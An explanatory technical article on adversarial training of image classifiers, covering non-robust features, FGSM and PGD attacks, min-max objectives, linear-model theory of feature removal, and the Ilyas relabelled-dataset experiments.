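# Whether adversarial attacks measure the removal of non-robust features in adversarial training

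## What are non-robust features, and how is adversarial training meant to deal with them?

Non-robust features are patterns in data that help a classifier predict the correct label, but that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input can cancel or reverse. In adversarial training, a classifier learns from inputs that an attack has changed in this way, and researchers often describe this as removing non-robust features. Most work on both subjects concerns image classifiers.

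### Classifiers, losses and small perturbations

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image, a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, and returns one of $k$ labels. Its behaviour depends on parameters $\theta$, which in a neural network are the weights of its layers. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is small when the network assigns high probability to $y$ and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Standard training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss on the training images as small as possible, as a stand-in for the objective

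$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution that images and labels come from. Nothing in this objective constrains the classifier on images that $D$ almost never produces.

An adversarial example is an ordinary image changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person still sees the original object. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces such attacks back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed in 2004 by demonstrations of adversarial examples for linear spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy's and Biggio's groups independently found that gradient-based optimisation produces these inputs efficiently, and Szegedy's group named them adversarial examples.

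The attacker changes $x$ slightly by adding a perturbation $\delta$ whose size, measured in a stated norm, may not exceed a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The two most common norms are L-infinity, which is the largest absolute change to any single number in the image, and L2, which is the Euclidean length of $\delta$. Digital images usually store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each stored value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a channel at 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Some papers keep the original scale and write the same budget as $\epsilon = 8$.

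An L2 budget instead limits the total size of the perturbation. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, are 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change a single number by half its range, or all 3,072 by about 2.3 levels each. Changing every number by 8 levels stays within the L-infinity budget of 8/255, but it gives an L2 length of about 1.74, which exceeds the L2 budget.

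*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivated the L-infinity norm by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. Budgets of 4/255 or 8/255 exceed this limit and rest on the looser idea that people barely notice the difference. A norm is only a rough proxy for what people notice, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that it makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

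In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues also explain how such small changes can matter. Suppose a classifier computes a linear score $w \cdot x$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Within an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, the attacker can shift every entry by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, for a total change of $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. With $n$ input pixels and an average absolute weight of $m$, the total is $\epsilon m n$, so the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels even though the budget per pixel stays fixed.

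### The min-max objective

Adversarial training builds the attacker into the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work has mostly adopted:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation holds the model fixed and looks for the allowed perturbation that raises its loss most, which is the problem an attacker faces. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters so that the loss is low even under that perturbation. If the value of the whole expression is close to zero, hardly any allowed perturbation can fool the classifier, however the attacker searches for one.

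That guarantee depends on solving the inner problem exactly, which nobody can do at scale for deep networks. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, note that the exact search is NP-hard and describe attacks as approximate solutions to it. An attack finds a perturbation within the budget, but the loss there may be below the true maximum. This also affects evaluation. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, but an attack tests only some of them, so the share classified correctly after a particular attack is always at least as high as the robust accuracy.

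Training alternates between attacking the model and updating it. For each batch of images, the attack computes perturbations against the current parameters, and the optimiser then takes an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Because this step changes the model, the attack must compute new perturbations for the next batch. Mądry and colleagues justify the parameter step with Danskin's theorem, by which, for a smooth function, the gradient of the loss at an inner maximiser gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. They concede that real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because the networks contain non-smooth units and the attacks find only approximate maximisers, so they rely on the observation that the procedure works anyway.

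Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on a loss that weighted clean and attacked images equally. Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images. Both methods are adversarial training, and neither requires a particular attack to generate the perturbations.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, which backpropagation delivers in one forward and one backward pass. This is the same calculation that training uses, except that it asks how the loss changes with the pixels and not with the weights. Near $x$ the loss is roughly linear:

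$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g \cdot \delta.$$

An L-infinity budget restricts each entry of $\delta$ separately, so the best choice for the attacker is to give every entry its full size $\epsilon$ and the sign of the matching entry of $g$. The attacked image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

and the linear approximation predicts a rise in the loss of $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds a practical last step: clipping the result to the valid pixel range, because a channel cannot go below 0 or above 255.

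FGSM therefore solves the inner maximisation exactly whenever the loss depends on the input only through a linear score. Take logistic regression with labels $y = \pm 1$ and loss $\log(1+\exp(-y(w\cdot x+b)))$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is a negative multiple of $y\,w$, so one FGSM step lowers the margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and no allowed perturbation can lower it further. In a deep network, the gradient can change within the budget, so the corner of the box that FGSM picks using the gradient at $x$ may not have the highest loss, or even a high loss.

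Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bending by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. The name comes from minimisation: the method descends on the negative of the loss, which means that it climbs the loss. For an L-infinity budget it begins with a random start, $x^0 = x + u$, where each entry of $u$ comes from a uniform distribution between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. It then repeats

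$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

for a fixed number of steps. Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it.

With an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each number separately. Suppose a channel has the value 120, the budget is 8 levels and the step size is 2. The random start might put the channel at 125. If the gradient is positive there, the first step takes it to 127. If the gradient is positive again, the second step takes it to 129, and the projection brings it back to the limit of 128. If the gradient at the new image is negative, the next step lowers the channel to 126, a correction that FGSM cannot make because it takes only one step.

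Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, within a budget of 8. Seven such steps cover 14 levels, nearly the full width of the allowed interval, so the end point depends little on where the search began. The search starts from a new random point each time an image is reused in training, so Mądry and colleagues saw no need for several restarts within one batch. Each extra PGD step adds training time because it requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

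For an L2 budget the step usually follows the gradient itself and not its signs. Vérine and Delattre, in *Projet IA*, a set of course slides, write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_2\big(x^t + \eta\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big),$$

with step size $\eta$ and with $\Pi_2$ as the projection onto the L2 ball around $x$. If the accumulated perturbation is longer than $\epsilon$, this projection shrinks it to length $\epsilon$ and keeps its direction. Either version also has a targeted form, in which the attacker picks a particular wrong label and steps so as to lower the loss for that label.

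### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Neither algorithm refers to features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) made the connection by arguing that a standard classifier is vulnerable because it has learned patterns that really do predict the label but that small perturbations can overturn. Its definitions assume two classes, with labels $y \in \{-1, +1\}$. A feature is any function $f$ from images to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data, such as a score for how furry an image looks.

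A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the correct label on unperturbed data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma,$$

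where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations and the infimum is the lowest value that any of them can produce. A useful, non-robust feature is one that is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. Because that condition includes $\gamma = 0$, it strictly requires the worst-case correlation to be negative, which means that the attack can reverse the feature. Common usage is looser and also counts features whose correlation an attack can merely cancel.

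Robust usefulness is easy to calculate for a linear feature $f(x) = w \cdot x + c$. Leaving aside the limits of the pixel range, the worst perturbation within an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$ lowers $y \cdot f(x)$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ on every image, so a feature with usefulness $\rho$ has robust usefulness $\rho - \epsilon\|w\|_1$. Take two features that both have a usefulness of 0.5 on clean images, one with $\|w\|_1 = 5$ and the other with $\|w\|_1 = 50$. At a budget of 8/255, the first has a robust usefulness of about 0.34 and the second about −1.07. The second is robust at 2/255 but not at 3/255, so whether a feature is robust depends on the budget.

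Ilyas and colleagues treat a classifier as the sign of a weighted sum of features, $C(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(b + \sum_f w_f f(x))$. Standard training lowers the loss by using any useful feature, and its objective doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. The adversarial loss does, because an attacker can raise it by exploiting a non-robust feature that carries weight. Minimising that loss, they write, can be viewed as preventing the classifier from learning "a useful but non-robust combination of features".

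The word "combination" limits the claim. Let $r$ be a robust feature and $n$ a fragile pattern, and suppose a network computes both $r + n$ and $r - n$. Each of these can be non-robust, because an attack can lower it by changing $n$. Their sum is $2r$, which is robust. A classifier that adds them has a low adversarial loss and still gives weight to two non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is loose in a related way. A robust useful feature plus a fragile useless one formally counts as a useful non-robust feature, though hardly anyone would mean that by the term. They regard their experiments as evidence that the patterns they found are not artificial in this way.

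Later papers have adjusted these definitions. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) judges every feature under the same perturbation, the one that most increases the model's loss, whereas Ilyas and colleagues use the worst perturbation for each feature separately. If a model gives a fragile feature almost no weight, the perturbation that most increases the loss may leave that feature unchanged. The feature would then count as robust under the definition of Mouton and colleagues, even though a different perturbation of the same size would overturn it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) extends the formulas to many classes and requires a feature to be a property of the data. It reserves the term "adversarial bug" for an adversarial example that exploits a blind spot in one particular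 set of trained weights and adds or removes no predictive pattern.

### Four meanings of "removal"

Writers on adversarial training say that it removes, discards, suppresses or unlearns non-robust features, and these verbs cover at least four different events.

An attack can remove a feature from an input by shifting the image's pixels so that the feature no longer indicates the correct label. The original image still contains the feature, and the model can still respond to it.

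A non-robust feature can be removed from a training set. Ilyas and colleagues use "remove" in this sense when they rebuild a dataset so that, ideally, the features of an adversarially trained model keep their correlation with the labels and every other feature has none. In ordinary training on such data, learning the removed features would not help a model predict the labels. Crawford and colleagues dispute that the rebuilt datasets are free of these features.

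Removing a model's reliance on a feature does not change the data. The pattern is still in the image and still predicts the label, but the model's output does not depend on it. In the weighted vote above, either $w_f$ is zero or the contributions of several features cancel. Mouton and colleagues are referring to reliance when they describe adversarial training as encouraging a model to ignore non-robust cues. Reliance can also be reduced without being eliminated.

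In the strictest sense, a feature is removed when the model no longer represents it internally. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) studies a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each feature has its own column of weights leading into the hidden layer, and Elimadi counts the feature as dropped when the length of that column is below 0.01. A network cannot rely on a feature that never enters its hidden layer, but it can encode a feature in its middle layers and still give it no weight in the output. Real image networks have no ready-made column of weights to measure for each feature.

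FGSM and PGD can remove non-robust features only from an input, because they change images while the model stays fixed. The outer minimisation of adversarial training changes the model, so natural images keep every non-robust pattern they had before training. When researchers credit adversarial training with removing features, they must mean removing the model's reliance on them or its representation of them. Yet they usually report accuracy under attack, which is the share of perturbed inputs the model labels correctly. This accuracy is plausibly related to reliance, because attacks can exploit fragile features that a model relies on heavily. A model on which attacks fail should therefore rely on such features less. But attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, and it is unclear how far a tool that acts on inputs can measure a change in the model.

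## Does a worst-case perturbation erase a non-robust feature or reverse it?

An attack that overturns a feature can either erase it or reverse it. Erasure brings the feature's correlation with the label to zero, so a model trained on the attacked data can learn nothing from that feature. Reversal flips the sign of the correlation, so the feature reliably predicts the wrong label, and a model could learn to use it with the opposite sign. In linear models, we can calculate exactly which of the two happens and how training on the attacked data then affects the weights.

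### One strong feature and many weak ones

Much of the theory starts from a data model that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d+1$ entries:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

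The first entry is a strong feature that matches the label with probability $p$, say 0.95. Each of the other $d$ entries is a weak feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $y$ is the label. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. But the noise in the weak features is independent, so averaging them cancels most of it. The average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, and it predicts the label correctly more than 99% of the time. A standard classifier therefore does better with the average than with the strong feature.

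Suppose an attacker can change every entry by up to $\epsilon = 2\eta$, here 0.06. This is far too little to flip a strong feature that takes the values $\pm 1$, but it is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The accuracy of the averaging classifier then drops below 1%.

The attack gives the weak features of an input with label $+1$ exactly the distribution they have in a clean input with label $-1$, so it reverses them. Tsipras and colleagues use this reversal to prove a limit on every classifier, linear or not: if its clean accuracy is $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$. If $p = 0.95$ and a classifier has 99% clean accuracy, then the strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs but the classifier errs on only 1%. It must therefore overrule the strong feature in at least four fifths of the cases where that feature is wrong.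 An attacked input with a correct strong feature and reversed weak ones looks the same as one of those cases, so the classifier overrules the strong feature just as often, now mistakenly, and its robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%.

### Usefulness minus fragility

For any linear feature, one formula gives the budget at which weakening turns into reversal. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, takes inputs with mean zero and writes the feature as $f(x) = a\cdot x / \|a\|_\Sigma$, where $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a \cdot x$ over the data. The subtraction already shown for an L-infinity budget then extends to any norm:

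$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The first term is the feature's correlation with the label. The second is the budget times a measure of fragility. The numerator of that measure, $\|a\|_*$, is the dual norm, which is the largest change in $a \cdot x$ that a perturbation of size one can cause. It equals the sum of absolute weights for an L-infinity budget and the Euclidean length of $a$ for an L2 budget. The attack weakens the feature when the difference between the two terms is positive, erases it when the difference is zero, and reverses it when the difference is negative.

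Goh plotted the usefulness and robustness of features for classifying CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs, using the singular vectors of the data as features and an L2 attacker. The high-frequency features were less useful and less robust than the others, and none of the plotted features were useful but fragile. Goh could build such a feature by adding up all the features below a robustness threshold, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation with the label. This applies the averaging trick of the Tsipras model to real images.

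A second construction, by Goh, combines a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture counts as a non-robust feature under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. An attack can make the mixture's correlation with the label negative by changing only the useless part, while the pattern that predicts the label stays almost the same. A negative value in the formula therefore does not prove that the attack reversed a predictive pattern in the data. Goh considers it an open problem to find a short definition that separates the two constructions.

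### A worked example

Suppose a classifier predicts $y$ from the sign of the sum of 100 independent features, each with mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 1. The sum has mean $10y$ and standard deviation 10, so the probability that its sign is correct is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $-1$, which is 84.1%.

An L-infinity attacker subtracts $\epsilon y$ from each feature. The table compares the original classifier on the attacked data with a classifier refitted to that data.

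| Budget per feature | Mean of each feature after the attack | Original classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.1y$ | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.05 | $0.05y$ | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 | $-0.05y$ | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 0.2 | $-0.1y$ | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.3 | $-0.2y$ | 2.3% | 97.7% |

At a budget of 0.1, each attacked feature has the same distribution for both labels, so no classifier can do better than chance. At 0.2, the original classifier fails, but the attacked features contain as much information about the label as the clean ones, and a refitted classifier can use it by giving every feature a negative weight. At 0.3, the attacked data are easier to classify than the clean data. The extra information comes from the attacker, who uses the correct label to choose the direction of the shift. In a linear model, that shift is the same for every input of a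 class, so it encodes the label in the data.

The original classifier's accuracy falls steadily down the table, while the information in the features falls and then rises again. Accuracy under attack alone therefore doesn't distinguish a budget that erases the features from one that reverses them, unless two-class accuracy is well below 50%, which is a sign of reversal.

Goh's formula gives the same turning point. A single feature has a usefulness of about 0.1 and a fragility of about 1, while the sum of the 100 features has a usefulness of 0.71 and a fragility of 7.1. Summing raises usefulness and fragility by the same factor of about seven, so a budget of 0.1, the mean of each feature, cancels the usefulness of the sum just as it does for a single feature.

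A perturbation erases a feature only if the shift exactly matches the feature's mean. Real inputs have many features with different means, so one budget will weaken some, reverse others, and erase hardly any. Against a fixed linear classifier, the loss keeps rising after a feature's correlation passes zero, so FGSM and PGD use their whole budget rather than stopping at erasure. They therefore normally reverse a feature whose mean is below the budget.

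### Why the min-max solution still drops these features

Adversarial training can discard features that remain informative under attack because, in the min-max objective, the attacker chooses the perturbation after the model's weights are set. The classifier with negative weights is 84.1% accurate against the old attack, which had a budget of 0.2 and targeted the original positive weights. Against a new attack aimed at its own weights, its accuracy is only 0.1%, because it starts with 15.9% accuracy on clean data and the attacker pushes the features the other way. The original positive weights did better, with 15.9% accuracy under the attack aimed at them.

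For a linear classifier the worst perturbation is $-y\,\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$, and substituting it removes the inner maximisation altogether. With the hinge loss of a support vector machine, which is zero once the margin $y\,w\cdot x$ reaches 1, and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the objective becomes

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w\cdot x + \epsilon\|w\|_1)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2.$$

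The attack subtracts $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ from every margin, so a feature with mean $\mu_i y$ and weight $w_i$ contributes $w_i\mu_i - \epsilon|w_i|$ to the average margin. This contribution is at most $|w_i|(|\mu_i| - \epsilon)$, which is never positive when $|\mu_i| \le \epsilon$. In that case, since the features are independent and the loss is convex, setting a nonzero $w_i$ to zero cannot raise the expected loss and strictly lowers the penalty on large weights, so the optimal weight is zero.

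The outer minimisation removes the non-robust feature. The attack only adds a penalty of $\epsilon$ per unit of absolute weight, and the minimisation drops any feature that contributes less than this penalty. The model would use a weak feature again if its mean in the training data were raised above $\epsilon$.

Tsipras and colleagues proved the result for their normally distributed features with $\epsilon \ge 2\eta$. When $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p \le 0.975$, standard training gives more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack, whereas minimising the adversarial loss gives accuracy $p$ on both. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to features with any distribution, provided that they are independent given the label and their means are symmetric between the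 classes, and lowers the threshold to $\epsilon \ge |\mu_i|$. In the worked example, the exact solution therefore drops the features at any budget of 0.1 or more, whether the attack erases or reverses them.

The term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ resembles L1 weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of absolute weights. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that weight decay is added to the training cost and always applies, while the adversarial term is inside the loss and stops mattering once the margins are large enough to absorb it. They saw this difference on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Adversarial training of a neural network worked well with $\epsilon = 0.25$, but even an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training set. If a linear model fits its attacked training data with large margins, the attack therefore puts little pressure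 on it to drop the fragile features it still uses. The derivation above uses the separate penalty $\lambda$ to settle such cases.

Tsipras and colleagues checked the prediction with a linear classifier that distinguishes fives from sevens in MNIST, at a budget of 0.2. The calculation suggests a cut-off: a pixel should help only if its correlation with the label, $|\mathbb{E}[y x_i]|$, is at least $\epsilon$. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels with very low correlations, and the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a threshold that depended on $\epsilon$. On the training set, standard training reached 98.4% clean accuracy and 13.7% under attack, against 94.1% and 76.1% for adversarial training. The sum of absolute weights fell from 41.1 to 13.7, which cuts the most that an attacker can take from the score from 8.2 to 2.7. (The published test figures are less reliable.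 They give the adversarially trained model 70.05% on clean images and 74.65% under attack, and a worst-case attack cannot raise a linear model's accuracy.)

A smaller sum of weights could result from shrinking every weight equally, so the cut-off is better evidence of removal. Tsipras and colleagues also deleted the weakly correlated pixels and trained a standard classifier on the rest. With few enough pixels left, that classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. At least on this task, adversarial training did not produce the most robust choice of features.

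### What happens when each side responds in turn

The exact solution accounts for how the attack changes with the model's weights. The adversarial training algorithm instead alternates between attacking the current model and fitting the model to the attacked data. Balcan and colleagues study this alternation as a game in which each player makes the best reply to the other's last move. The attacker finds the exact worst perturbation for the current weights, and the model then fully minimises its loss with that perturbation held fixed.

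Under these rules, a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature cannot keep its sign from one round to the next. In the worked example with a budget of 0.2, the attacker moves each mean from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, and the refitted model has negative weights. The attacker then moves each mean from $0.1y$ to $0.3y$ instead, and the refitted model has positive weights again, as at the start. The model with negative weights correctly classifies 84.1% of the data it was fitted to, but only 0.1% after the next attack. For the model with positive weights, accuracy falls from 99.9% to 15.9%.

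Balcan and colleagues prove that in a model like that of Tsipras, the weights never converge if the budget exceeds twice the mean of every weak feature, there are enough weak features, and $\lambda$ is large enough. Under these conditions, a guaranteed share of the squared weight stays on the non-robust features in every round. In the table above, twice the mean is also the budget at which the reversed features become as informative as the clean ones.

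The same game has a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. At this equilibrium, the attacker shifts each robust feature by the full budget but shifts each non-robust feature only by its own mean $\mu_i$, which erases its average association with the label. The refitted model then gives the non-robust features zero weight, so the attacker can't increase the loss by shifting them further. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the game has this classifier, which also solves the min-max objective.

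Erasure stabilises training in theory, but maximising the loss gives no reason to choose it. Once the weight differs from zero at all, the best attack uses the full budget again. Moving the feature's mean to zero also hides it only from linear classifiers. A non-linear model might still exploit any difference in the shape of the two classes' distributions. Balcan and colleagues mention an alternative definition that would cover this case, under which a feature is non-robust if some perturbation makes its whole distribution nearly the same for both classes.

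Balcan and colleagues compare alternating training with direct minimisation of the exact objective, which they call optimal adversarial training. The synthetic data have one strong feature that matches the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak ones, each with mean $0.01y$ and standard deviation 0.01. Both methods train for 50 time steps on 10,000 examples, with a perturbation budget of 0.02. Because the model is linear, robust accuracy can be measured exactly from each point's distance to the decision boundary.

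| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating training | 100% | 0% |
| Exact objective | 70% | 70% |

The strong feature alone can achieve the 70%. The alternating model's weights kept fluctuating and stayed large on the weak features. Direct minimisation left only small weights there, which were not exactly zero because stochastic gradient descent does not reach the optimum. The experiment's settings do not meet the sufficient condition in the non-convergence theorem, so the failure seems to extend beyond the cases the theorem covers.

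### Small steps instead of full refits

In practice, Mądry and colleagues take one gradient step on each batch of attacked images and then compute a new attack, so the model never fully fits an old perturbation.

The worked example shows how much this changes. Let the budget be 0.2 and the learning rate 0.01, and suppose that every attacked margin is still below 1, so that the hinge loss is active everywhere. One gradient step changes each weight by

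$$0.01\,\big(0.1 - 0.2\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i)\big),$$

which is $-0.001$ for a positive weight and $+0.003$ for a negative one. A weight of 0.05 shrinks to zero in about 50 steps. After that it jitters within a few thousandths of zero, because the attack changes direction as soon as the sign does, and a decaying learning rate would shrink the jitter too. At a budget of 0.05, a positive weight grows by 0.0005 per step, and the model keeps the feature. If the trainer instead froze the attack with budget 0.2 for hundreds of steps, the weight would carry on past zero and build up on the negative side, as it does in the game.

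In the synthetic experiment, Balcan and colleagues noticed that the alternating model had larger positive than negative weights, which helped it reach 100% clean accuracy. The asymmetry between the two step sizes may also explain this difference in weights. Their attack moves the mean of a weak feature to $-0.01y$ when its weight is positive and to $0.03y$ when it is negative, which gives the model a stronger training signal in favour of positive weights.

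Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of an optimal reply in every round may fail in practice, because PGD and stochastic gradient descent only approximate one. This matters a great deal for linear models, because the cycle comes from fitting each attack too thoroughly, not from attacking the data itself.

Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, had already proved a similar contrast between refitting and gradient steps in a different setting. They assume an L2 attack and linearly separable data with a margin $\gamma$ larger than the budget $\epsilon$. Their procedure gives refitting a better chance than Balcan's does, because it keeps all attacked examples from earlier rounds and picks a classifier that gets them all right. Even on a dataset of two points, an unlucky choice among those classifiers can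 still leave the margin tiny for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension. With gradient steps on freshly attacked inputs, the margin becomes as large as the budget within a number of rounds polynomial in $1/(\gamma - \epsilon)$.

They prove an especially simple bound for a version of the perceptron, an old algorithm that updates its weights only on inputs it gets wrong. When every input has length at most 1, the attacked version stops after at most

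$$\left(\frac{1+\epsilon}{\gamma-\epsilon}\right)^2$$

updates, which is 25 for a margin of 0.5 and a budget of 0.25. Experiments with logistic regression on synthetic points and on two species from the Iris flower dataset agreed with the theory: training on attacked inputs quickly reached a margin equal to the budget, and ordinary gradient descent took much longer.

Charles and colleagues explain the difference with Danskin's theorem, which Mądry and colleagues had used to justify their own gradient steps. For a linear model with a convex loss, the robust loss is also convex in the weights, so small steps cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. This convexity does not depend on the data being separable, although the convergence rates of Charles and colleagues do. Small steps therefore lead towards the exact min-max solution, which puts zero weight on non-robust features,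 even though every individual attack reverses those features. The MNIST classifier that Tsipras and colleagues trained by gradient descent fits this account.

Deep networks meet neither condition, since their robust loss is not convex and attacks on them do not find the exact maximum. As a partial substitute, Mądry and colleagues argue that if an attack finds the worst perturbation within only part of the allowed region, the gradient there is still a descent direction for the min-max problem restricted to that part. This argument covers only the perturbations that the attack can reach, so it gives no reason to expect the model to drop a feature that only other perturbations can reverse. For one kind of two-layer network, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that adversarial training converges to robust features.

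Networks can also fit their attacks too closely without a full refit. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) studies robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on test images declines late in adversarial training. It describes this as a contest between attacker and trainer, who stay in balance as long as the network cannot memorise the non-robust features that the attack puts into the training images. When the learning rate drops, the network fits its data more closely and begins to memorise these features, which attacks on test images can then exploit. Injecting stronger non-robust features into the training images made test robustness decline more, and the effect was less obvious when the learning rate stayed constant.

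## Can a model learn from adversarial perturbations alone?

A new model can learn to classify ordinary images from training images that all seem mislabeled and are linked to their labels only by a small adversarial perturbation. This result is the main evidence that attacks on deep networks reverse non-robust features. In a linear model, the mean of each feature shows whether an attack has reversed it, but nobody can list the features of a deep network. Ilyas and colleagues therefore tested for reversal indirectly, by training a new model on attacked images and checking what it learned.

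### Two relabelled training sets

The procedure starts with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, that has had standard training on the original images. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, Ilyas and colleagues pick a target class $t$ and run a targeted PGD attack on the network:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x', t).$$

The attack takes 100 steps within an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The attacked image is added to the new training set with the label $t$. For example, a cat image perturbed towards "deer" still looks like a cat to a person but is labelled "deer".

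In the random-label set, which Ilyas and colleagues call $\hat{D}_{\text{rand}}$, the target class is drawn at random for each image. In the fixed-label set, $\hat{D}_{\text{det}}$, the target is always the next class in the list, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer is labeled "dog". The researchers train a new classifier on each set in the standard way and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

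| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on nine equally common classes. The fixed-label result is more surprising. The visible content of those training images predicts their labels perfectly, but a model that relied on it would learn, for example, to call anything catlike a deer, and would get almost every test image wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must come from patterns that match the new labels in training and the true labels at test time, and only the perturbations could have supplied them.

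In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) contrast this outcome with what would happen if adversarial examples were only flaws in the attacked model. Suppose the model gives a large weight to a coordinate that predicts nothing in natural images. An attack can fool the model by slightly changing that coordinate. A second model trained on the attacked images would learn to use the coordinate too, but would do no better than chance on real test images.

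The same reasoning applies to Goh's mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. An attack flips only the useless part, so a model trained on the fixed-label set would associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail the test. Such mixtures therefore cannot account for the 43.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 model on a test set whose labels were shifted in the same way as the training labels. Its predictions matched the shifted labels on only 16.2% of images, so the model had learned mostly from the perturbations rather than from the visible content of the training images.

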